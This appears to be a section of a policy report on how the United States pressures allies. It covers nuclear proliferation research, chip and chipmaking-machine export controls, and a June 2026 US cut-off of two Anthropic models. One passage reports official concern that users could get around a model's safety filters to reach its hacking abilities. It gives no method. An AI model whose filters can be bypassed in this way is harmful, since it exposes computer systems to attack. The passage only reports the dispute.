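Since 1945, about thirty states have at least considered nuclear weapons. With so few cases, the results can depend on how researchers classify two or three of them, which they often disagree about. Lanoszka reproduces one widely used list but warns that some of its dates are debatable. The list dates the start of South Korea's program to 1959, more than a decade earlier than the evidence described above suggests. Lanoszka also complains that such datasets can include Indonesia because of what its leaders said but miss West Germany, Italy and Japan, which sought enrichment or reprocessing while deflecting scrutiny.

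These choices affect Miller's argument. According to the Brown University profile, Iran and Iraq were the only states that went ahead with new programs after 1980. Lanoszka's list dates both programs to 1976 and adds Algeria, Romania and Syria as later starters. None of those three depended on the United States, so they don't contradict Miller. Iran fits the argument less well because it was still an American partner in 1976, and the list also has Taiwan restarting its program in 1987. These two exceptions don't refute the tendency, but they matter because there are so few cases.

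Programs can also end without much pressure. Australia tried to buy nuclear weapons from Britain and then explored making its own. It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1973, after the Labor Party had come to power wanting to spend the money on other things, and Lanoszka thinks American coercion probably had little to do with it. Japan began to hedge in the late 1960s by making work on enrichment centrifuges a national priority. It ratified the treaty in 1976, mainly because of domestic politics and an inspection agreement it liked, and Washington had mostly avoided pressing it. A researcher who knew only that both countries depended on the United States and neither built a bomb might wrongly count them as successes for American pressure.

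Miller's finding that dependence deters states from starting programs is probably the most reliable result in this research, because it rests on the largest comparison and has a clear mechanism. I am much less certain how much of the decline in new programs it explains. Studies of guarantees reach different conclusions about which part of a guarantee matters, and I don't think this evidence shows whether troops or warheads matter more.

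### The argument over "friendly" proliferation

All of these studies largely assume that the United States opposes allied nuclear weapons. By 2026, some people in Washington were questioning that opposition. "Friendly proliferation" is the idea that the United States should let certain allies acquire nuclear weapons, or even help them do so.

Supporters of allied nuclear weapons programs have several motives. Doug Bandow of the Cato Institute, which favors a smaller American role abroad, has suggested that nuclear-armed allies in Asia would reduce the burden on the US military. The scholar Robert Kelly thinks a bomb may be South Korea's best remaining answer to North Korea. Elbridge Colby argued before joining the government that balancing China must sometimes take priority over nonproliferation. But as under secretary of defense for policy, he has said the United States would "strenuously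 oppose" such programs, particularly in Europe.

For *Friendly Proliferation*, a CSIS report, Chevreuil (2026) asked 42 experts at American think tanks and universities how people in their circles viewed the idea. Thirty-two defined it as an ally building its own nuclear arsenal, 5 as an ally being able to build one quickly, and 4 as an ally having more control over American weapons. Twenty-one described a negative outlook, which is exactly half, though Chevreuil calls it a majority. Another 15 described a mixed or increasingly positive outlook, 4 an explicitly positive one, and 2 said nobody around them discussed it. The 15 can't all be counted as supporters, because some said only that the idea had become easier to discuss.

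Dalton (2026), in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, sets out the case against allies acquiring nuclear weapons. If Japan had nuclear weapons and fought China over disputed territory, Beijing would still plan to strike American forces in the region. A nuclear-armed ally might also take more risks. In 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, sent drones over Pyongyang to try to provoke a North Korean response that would justify martial law. Dalton thinks this would have been more dangerous if South Korea had had the bomb. He adds that a country's nuclear weapons tend to outlast its friendships, as Washington learned with Pakistan.

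Much of this disagreement is about whether American forces should stay. Dalton's point about Japan is convincing as long as they do. Someone who wants to bring them home can reply that a nuclear-armed Japan would make that possible. But anyone who argues this accepts losing most of Washington's influence over Japan, and so concedes another of the opponents' arguments. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, made that argument in 1965, when he doubted that Washington could choose which countries got the bomb.

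In *Do Friends Let Friends Go Nuclear?*, Lind (2024) argues that Washington should listen to worried allies and offer them alternatives to building a bomb, such as hosting American nuclear weapons. She warns that if an ally decides to build one anyway, a harsh response could damage the alliance, because the ally will remember that the United States accepted British, French and Israeli nuclear weapons.

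### Germany, Poland, Japan and South Korea

Dalton lists Germany, Poland, Japan and South Korea among the friendly states where people now publicly debate a nuclear option. Public debate is far from a weapons program, and the four countries differ.

In Germany, Donald Trump's criticism of NATO during his first term opened a previously taboo debate about nuclear weapons. But Germany's anti-nuclear movement has deep political connections, and Lind thinks only a severe threat from Russia, together with serious doubts about the United States, would overcome it. Poland's government asked in 2023 to host American bombs under NATO's nuclear sharing, which gave the United States something to offer besides threats. Japan already has enrichment and reprocessing plants and could probably build a bomb faster than Poland, but its government has kept that option open for half a century without going further.

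Traditional forms of pressure look weakest in South Korea. In polls that Lind cites, about 70 percent of the public favored a South Korean bomb. After the Biden administration promised in 2023 to consult Seoul more closely on nuclear planning, the Asan Institute, a research center in Seoul, found that public confidence in American nuclear protection had fallen. Elites were more cautious. In a 2024 survey by the political scientist Victor Cha, conducted before Trump won the presidency again that November, 53 percent of elites opposed a bomb, but a majority said they would support one if an "America First" policy that disparaged allies and sought retrenchment returned to the White House.

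Doubts about American protection weaken a threat to withdraw it, but they weaken economic threats much less. All four countries trade heavily with the rest of the world, and Dalton notes that China has already seriously damaged the South Korean and Japanese economies over much smaller disputes. Developing a bomb would take several years, and an elected government would probably have to win at least one election in that time.

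It is less clear whether Washington would apply economic pressure. Dalton writes that American law would require sanctions, but Congress and several presidents found ways around similar laws for Pakistan. An ally that follows the debate in Washington might conclude, as Park Chung-hee's staff did about Israel, that the Americans would object at first and then accept the result. Colby's public opposition helps correct that impression, but he had earlier argued the other side. Dalton thinks some allies may wait for the 2028 presidential election before deciding.

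## US conditions on allies' chips and chip machines, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018 the United States has used its position in the chip industry to press allies and partners to limit their dealings with China. It has asked some to stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips, and has required others to give up Chinese equipment or customers as a condition of buying American AI chips. Washington was not trying to stop allies' own AI programs, but these cases are still relevant to such programs because an ally that wanted to train frontier models would depend on the same few suppliers.

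### Who controls which step

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips. The design software comes almost entirely from three companies based in the United States. Nvidia has no factories, so it sends its designs to a manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan.

In the factory, machines deposit a thin layer of material on a silicon wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the layer below. The factory repeats these steps dozens of times. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals, and Japanese and American companies make most of the machines for the steps other than lithography. The finished processor goes into a package with stacks of fast memory, mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea.

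ASML, in the Netherlands, makes most lithography machines and is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use longer-wavelength light. The best of these, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A factory can use them to make fairly advanced chips by exposing each layer several times, which is why Washington sought to restrict them as well as EUV machines.

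| Step | Main suppliers | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States |
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands, and the United States through parts |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States and Japan |
| Light-sensitive chemicals | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Japan |
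| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan, and the United States through machines |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, and the United States through machines |

The allies do control choke points, since Nvidia would have very little to sell without ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix. But ASML builds the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, and Taiwan relies on American arms. An ally that cut off the United States would also cut off every other country that buys Nvidia's chips.

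### The foreign direct product rule

A country's export law normally covers goods that leave its own territory, but the foreign direct product rule extends American law to goods made abroad. For the rule to apply, the maker must have used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose main equipment was made with such technology, and Washington must have listed the product, its destination or its buyer. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so in practice the listing determines whether the rule covers an advanced chip. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and shipped to Malaysia can need an American license even if it never enters the United States. A separate rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of American parts, normally 25 percent.

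The rule dates from 1959, but it became a major tool in the chip trade only in 2020, when the Commerce Department used it against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei, its second-largest customer, that May and ended shipments in September.

In October 2022 Commerce applied the rule to advanced chips and supercomputers in China generally. The department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, tightened those controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the rule to chipmaking machines. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which by then had their own controls, but not South Korea. An ally could therefore keep control of its own licensing as long as it licensed roughly as Washington wished.

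Threatening to cut a company off from American suppliers avoids much of the trouble with threatening to abandon an ally. President Johnson could not credibly threaten to pull every soldier out of Germany, but cutting off a company harms Washington much less, and Washington had shown with Huawei that it would do so. A company's lawyers also decide whether to comply, and they care less about national pride than a cabinet does. TSMC complied without Taiwan's government having to agree to anything.

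### ASML and the Dutch government

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. American officials spent months trying to stop the sale. They reportedly reminded the Dutch that the machine contained American parts, and they showed Prime Minister Mark Rutte intelligence about the possible consequences when he visited the White House in July 2019. The license had just expired, and the Dutch did not renew it. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026) credits the first Trump administration with "successfully pressing" the Dutch to halt these exports.

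Washington was pressing one of very few sellers over another country's program, as it had with the French reprocessing plant for South Korea. But France had little money at stake, while China has at times been ASML's largest market.

The controls of October 2022 stopped American toolmakers from supplying advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could still sell to them. In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to close most of that gap, but they never published the terms. That March the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, wrote to parliament that the government would create a national control list on security grounds. The letter named neither China nor ASML, according to techyes' *Netherlands china chip exports asml ultraviolet lithography*. From September, exporting the more advanced immersion machines required a Dutch license.

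Chinese chipmakers bought the machines they still could. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 49 percent in the first half of 2024. Most of these purchases were legal, but they weakened the controls because a factory can use a lithography machine for many years.

In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring export licenses for two older models of immersion machine that Washington had been controlling directly. This looked like another concession, but it also let ASML apply to The Hague instead of Washington. Two months later a congressional committee asked ASML for sensitive data on its exports to China, which prompted questions in the Dutch parliament (IO+, *European interests in chip industry further pressured by U.S. Congress's demands*, 2024).

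### The 150-day deadline

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking machines in China, after which the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill would cover all of ASML's immersion machines, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). The servicing limits would also affect machines ASML has already sold, which need regular maintenance to keep working.

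The Dutch objection to the bill is partly legal, according to *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), a member of parliament's questions with the trade minister's answers. Under European law, the Netherlands judges each export application on its merits and does not single out countries. The bill would require controls on whole countries, with applications refused by default. The minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, accepts that uncontrolled exports are a security risk, but he opposes one country writing another's export rules. *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* (Sterling and Alper) reports that he warned against "cooperation by force" in Washington that June. On the same trip, he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains.

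ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from about a third in 2025. Its total sales in the third quarter were €11.7 billion (Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*), so at that share, sales to China would be roughly €2.3 billion a quarter. JPMorgan estimates that the MATCH Act would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10 percent (葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). ASML has record sales and could survive that loss. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would only make Chinese rivals build their own machines sooner. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and China was already spending heavily on its own machines, much as France was already building a bomb when Washington refused it computers. But he may be right about the older machines, which are easier to copy than EUV machines.

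China could also punish ASML for obeying US conditions. Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* that a Chinese decree allows countermeasures against foreign organizations that help carry out another country's extraterritorial laws, and that Beijing has announced a list of offenders.

The Dutch have grounds to complain of inconsistency. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for some American chip exports to China with case-by-case review. The bill would forbid the Dutch to take the same approach with machines. One argument for treating the two differently is that a machine sold to China helps it make more chips, while a chip does not. Even so, the arrangement lets an American company sell while a Dutch one may not, and Washington decides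 which sales are allowed.

By early December, sponsors were trying to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defense bill for a vote before the holidays. The Dutch parliament had written to Congress asking it to reconsider, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten was looking for European support, according to *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026). Sjoerdsma said the Netherlands would "not be dictated to". If the bill passes, his government plans to consider countermeasures with the European Union and ask Washington not to enforce it, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper article that cites Reuters.

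According to 葉, the White House has told Europeans that Congress is acting alone. Fifty years earlier, Congress's hold on a reactor loan made the American threat to South Korea more believable, and the bill could have the same effect. But a president who cannot restrain Congress also cannot promise an ally that its next concession will be the last. Dutch governments made concessions in 2019, 2023 and 2024, and each time another demand followed. They have complied with nearly every demand so far, and their resentment seems to come more from the repeated demands and the way they are made than from the lost sales.

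### G42 changes sides

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. The Emirates host American forces, but G42 used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies. American officials feared that it would pass advanced technology to China. From October 2023, the Emirates needed American licenses for the best AI chips.

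In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that the company could not work with both the United States and China and was phasing out Chinese hardware. It then sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud, under security assurances negotiated with the US and UAE governments.

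The reward came slowly. The first large US approvals of chip exports to the Emirates went to American operators such as Microsoft. The Commerce Department did not approve exports to G42 itself until November 2025, when it authorized the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. By then the two governments had announced a very large data center campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and mainly American companies would use.

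G42 complied because it could not get chips of the same quality or in the same quantity elsewhere. Washington could offer the chips as a reward and threaten to withhold them, which eased the double credibility problem. It could release them in batches and stop if G42 broke its word, and G42 could see whether Washington was keeping the bargain. The arrangement resembles the supply of reactor fuel to Taiwan, which also needed repeated deliveries.

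The Chinese ties are harder to verify because investments are easy to transfer, whereas an inspector can check a building for Huawei servers. Another Abu Dhabi fund linked to Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly took over managing G42's technology fund, so some of the state's Chinese interests may only have changed managers. There was little public resentment, probably because the Emirates got a good deal.

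The Emirati case comes closest of these to conditions on an ally's own AI program. Washington did not ask the Emirates to stop training open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they continued to do so. It did settle whose hardware they would use and gave an American company a seat on the board. By this report's measure, the outcome was "limited".

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to turn such bargains into a system for the whole world. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could buy practically none. Everyone else faced a cap on imports. (The rule also controlled the trained parameters of some advanced AI models.)

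The caps used a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × the length in bits of the numbers used**

Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when it appeared in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800. Dividing each limit by that figure converts it into a number of H100s.

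| Limit | TPP | In H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule: a capped country's imports, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
| Diffusion Rule: one buyer's yearly allowance without a license | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| November 2026 rule: a data center's compute for Chinese companies | 12 million | about 760 |

By late 2024 the American company xAI had 100,000 chips of this class in a single data center, twice what a capped country would have been allowed over three years. A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with the US government, and selected companies could import more. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes the small yearly allowance, which would have been enough for a university but not for a frontier developer.

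The capped countries included Israel, Switzerland and several NATO members, among them Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, though the Union is meant to be a single market. Chips going to the most trusted companies, chiefly large American cloud providers, did not count against a country's cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources*. Microsoft could therefore have built a large data center in Poland, while the cap would have limited a Polish company that wanted to build its own.

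Most of the requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Allies had protested, but so had the industry (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)), and Nvidia stood to lose many sales, so it is uncertain how much the allies influenced the decision. The administration did say that the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

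Because the caps never took effect, nobody knows whether allies would have complied with them. The protests do suggest that publicly ranking allies provokes objections that private pressure avoids. The Dutch could play down their 2023 concession by leaving China out of the letter, while Poland's rank below Spain was published in an official US document.

### The rule of November 2026

American controls on chips had a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a Malaysian data center (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a law firm's 2026 note). The Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese-owned company needed a license to receive such chips even in Singapore or the Emirates (Greenberg Traurig's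 *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*), but renting them from someone else did not count as receiving them.

Some companies may also have moved the chips themselves. In November 2026, press reports alleged that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary and found server racks without the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of his ties to a businesswoman at Megaspeed.

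Days later, on 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a new rule, which took effect on the 19th. A seller now needs a license to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Data centers that already provide this much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. The rule also repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, which Washington had stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier.

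Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that the chips will end up elsewhere (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Thailand is an American treaty ally, and Singapore regularly hosts American warships.

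Some evasion will continue. The limit applies to a single data center or to several linked to work as one, so Chinese companies could rent a few hundred chips at each of many separate sites. This would help them run finished models for customers, but training a frontier model usually takes many thousands of closely connected chips, so the rule should restrict training more. Smuggling is a harder problem because chips are small and sell through many dealers, much like the centrifuge parts that Pakistan bought in the late 1970s. China could hardly hide an EUV machine, which is as big as a bus and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running.

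The Southeast Asian governments reacted mildly. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her country did not want to be a transit point for chips bound for China and would examine data center companies more closely. Indonesia was reviewing the rule, and Malaysia had already begun checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips. Singapore defended its reputation and said it was talking to Washington about "trusted access" for its companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Unlike the Dutch, none of them threatened countermeasures. They buy the chips and have no company like ASML to bargain with, and each wants investors to trust its data centers. The rule was also only days old. Because a license requirement can be anything from a formality to a ban, the number of applications Washington approves will probably matter more to them than the rule's text.

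The exemption for American buyers repeats one in the Diffusion Rule, although sellers have to report these sales. An American cloud company can equip a data center in Johor, Malaysia, without a license, while a Malaysian company there has to apply for one. Treating them differently makes sense as a precaution against smuggling, since American companies are easier to punish. It also means that an ally can host a great deal of computing power without owning much of it.

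## The 2026 cut-off of US models and the allied response

An ally that owns few chips can use frontier AI by paying an American company for access over the internet. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from using two of the most capable models, and lifted the ban after eighteen days. Allies saw how quickly they could lose access to a model they did not control, even though the US had demanded nothing of them.

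### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for vetting new models. Developers would show the US government their most powerful models, as defined by a classified threshold, before anyone else saw them, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense research institute RUSI. A week later Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 to the general public. It had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding software flaws and which Anthropic offered only to selected organizations. Fable 5 had extra filters to block dangerous uses.

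On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

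A second letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company had promised to let federal authorities test future models before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating security flaws.

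The government's stated worry was that hostile users could get around Fable's filters and reach the hacking abilities underneath. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique it had seen was narrow, had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, and gave users nothing they could not get from rival models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the problem down, but the government published no evidence to settle the matter.

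Anthropic also conceded that probably no developer can make its filters perfect. That should concern allies more than the details of this case do, because if one imperfect filter is reason enough to cut off foreigners, Washington could justify cutting them off from almost any frontier model.

### Treating access as an export

The letter rested on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that a particular export needs a license because the item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

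Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking machines to specific Chinese customers. The letters are private and take effect at once, which makes them convenient in an emergency. But the department had never before used one against every foreigner. Neither legal ground explains why a British hospital should need a license because of a risk from Russian intelligence.

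The letter also stretched the meaning of "export". A model's trained parameters, or weights, are a file that someone can copy and take abroad, so the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled some of them. But a customer who uses Fable 5 in Toronto never receives that file. Anthropic's computers run the model and send only the answer across the border. Under the Commerce Department's long-standing opinions on remote computing, such use was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which Mayer Brown points out would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

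An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls soon afterwards, which gave the courts less reason to decide whether it had. The November 2026 chip rule avoided that question by requiring a license to sell the chips rather than to use them remotely.

The June reasoning can be read as covering only models that could help someone attack computer systems. If it is read more broadly, the department could require a license for foreigners to use many other American cloud services, on which allied governments and companies depend far more than they do on Fable 5.

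### What the allies asked for

G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still off. President Emmanuel Macron said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep cutting-edge AI to itself, and warned that American companies could lose value if they switched access off like a light, according to Newsday (2026). Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany told reporters that every country should be able to benefit from the technology, but that Europe also had to catch up, The National (2026) reported.

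Over dinner, several delegations discussed a possible exemption with Lutnick. Diplomats quoted in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) said it would let a limited number of "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, keep access to American frontier models. The European Union also wanted access to Mythos to study what the model might do to banks' computer systems, since no European bank had been allowed to use it. In their closing statement, the leaders promised closer coordination on AI and assigned studies to finance officials and regulators. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reported that the exemption was still only under discussion. Nine days later, Lutnick's second letter used "trusted partners" to mean American organizations.

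The European Union tried again at the end of the month. Roberto Viola, its most senior official for digital policy, went to Washington to sign the non-binding declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. The declaration had brought together 24 governments, according to *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (Kerry, 2026). Viola's first request was a guarantee that Europe could keep buying advanced American chips and using American models. He came home without one, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026), an article for CEPA, a research center in Washington.

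The European Union joined the American supply-chain pact without any promise of supplies. France dropped its objections to membership after Washington gave informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on ASML's machines. The White House may be unable to keep those assurances, because they did not bind Congress, which already had the MATCH Act before it.

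After the June controls ended, companies did not regain the freedom to release models when they liked. OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June, at first only for partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said this kind of arrangement should not become the long-term default, and both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a written procedure, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By October the administration had an unpublished framework, which Conner (2026) called a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it allowed developers to share them with foreign governments.

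This uncertainty is a practical problem for allies, who could at least try to qualify for an exemption if they knew the rules. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the model came out in June, yet the letter treated British users like any other foreigners.

### Kill switch or improvised safety measure?

Many Europeans saw the episode as proof that Washington has a "kill switch" for their AI. Forrest Whiting's *AI showdown at G7* (2026) reported during the summit that fears of a kill switch had "rarely felt more real". Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice president for technology sovereignty, called the cut-off "another wake-up call". RUSI concluded that the United States can cut allied users off from a frontier model overnight.

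Reiners thinks these fears are overblown. He believes officials reacted hastily to a reported security flaw and used export controls because they had no other tool. He argues that a government that wanted to coerce its allies would not start by ordering its own most profitable companies to stop selling.

Some observers also saw a domestic motive for the June letter, which was to punish Anthropic further. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused contract terms that could have allowed their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the letter was aimed at Anthropic or came from "extreme national-security hawkery" (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The limits on OpenAI's release two weeks later make a simple vendetta against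 Anthropic less likely.

The evidence favors the view that the United States was improvising rather than trying to coerce its allies. The ban failed Schelling's test for a coercive threat because no allied government could have ended it by making a concession. The controls ended after Anthropic, not Germany or Japan, made promises. The United States did not use any of its measures in this episode to ask an ally to stop training its own models.

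But motive matters less to the dispute than Reiners suggests, because the kill-switch argument is mainly about what Washington can do. The June letter took effect within hours, whatever the reason for it. His point that Washington has better ways to coerce its allies is not very comforting to them either. Reiners himself criticizes the administration for wanting allies to commit to American technology while reserving the right to use their dependence against them.

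Under the earlier formula for fighters and satellites, an ally should build its own version if A + c × V > X, where A is the gain from building, c is the chance of a cut-off (whether from malice or panic), V is the loss from a cut-off and X is the extra cost of building. For AI, X has to include the disadvantage of using a weaker model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 10, V is 200 and X is 30. If a government puts the chance of a cut-off at 5 percent, the left-hand side is 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 20, and it should keep buying American models. If the events of June lead it to raise that estimate to 15 percent, the total rises to 40 and it should build its own.

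A reasonable government might not raise its estimate that far. The ban lasted less than three weeks and covered only two models, one of them three days old. It also hurt the United States, because Anthropic had to turn away its American customers too. That deterrent may not last, because a company that verified its users' nationality in advance could obey a similar order while still serving Americans. The order would then do much less harm to the United States.

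Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary in 2013, compares the reaction with the one that followed Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance that year. President Obama assured Americans that one of the programs did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. The administration later published far more about its surveillance and added safeguards for foreigners, but the distrust lasted. Europe's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. The comparison weakens the idea that distrust leads to independence, because more than a decade after the leaks, Europe was still paying American cloud and software companies over €260 billion a year, according to an estimate by the head of the French AI developer Mistral.

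### The case against sovereign AI, and the case for it

The fullest American argument against allied AI programs, *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (Helberg, 2026), appeared on 23 June, while Fable and Mythos were still unavailable. Helberg wrote it as the under secretary of state for economic affairs and the architect of Pax Silica. His immediate target was the United Nations, whose reports call for every country to have an "irreducible minimum" of its own computers, data and models.

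Helberg borrows his reasoning from Silicon Valley. A company that copies an existing product earns little because the market is crowded, so it does better to invent something new and have the market to itself. He thinks the same is true of countries. If forty governments each pay for a national model, he expects "synchronized mediocrity": forty copies of last year's technology, in markets too small to support them, while American companies move on to something newer.

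His example of a better approach is 5G, the mobile network standard. The United States had no major maker of the radio equipment, so it bought from trusted allies and concentrated on the software and cloud services that run over the network. Pax Silica is supposed to work the same way, with one member supplying computing power, another minerals, and others talent or capital. He thinks a country should value what its companies learn from using AI more than any model, since any model will be out of date within a year.

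He is probably right that forty separate frontier programs would waste a lot of money. The 5G example supports him less, because America's suppliers were companies in smaller allied countries that depended on American protection and so were unlikely to cut America off. A European country that buys American models is in the opposite position. The essay doesn't mention the cut-off, or say what a country should do if its trusted partner stops supplying it. American policy on this has also been inconsistent. In February Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had offered to help other countries achieve "strategic autonomy" in AI.

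Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, made the opposite case in an essay of 15 October called "Build or surrender". He was responding to some European leaders who had begun to say that the continent should leave the most advanced models to the United States and China. Mensch called this "a fundamental mistake", according to Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*. He wrote that Europe had made the same choice about the internet and was now suffering for it. Whoever owns a closed model decides its price, what customers may do with it and which versions stay available. Five days later he warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building.

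Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, added that software companies have begun to spend part of what they used to pay engineers on AI models. If the models are American, he argued, that money leaves Europe.

Mensch and Kutylowski both sell AI, so they would benefit from public support for European models, just as American exporters would benefit from Helberg's policy. Mensch's argument about control is stronger than his argument about trade, since the June letter had just provided an example of it. The trade argument depends on whether European models are good enough, because a company that pays less to America but uses a worse model may lose more in productivity than its country gains in the trade balance.

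The Europeans he was answering include Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and the head of Legora, a legal software company. They argue that Europe will gain more from using frontier AI widely than from building it. This is close to Helberg's view, and it makes sense for a continent with many large industrial companies and few AI developers. But this strategy requires a dependable supply of good models, and Viola had failed to get a guarantee of one.

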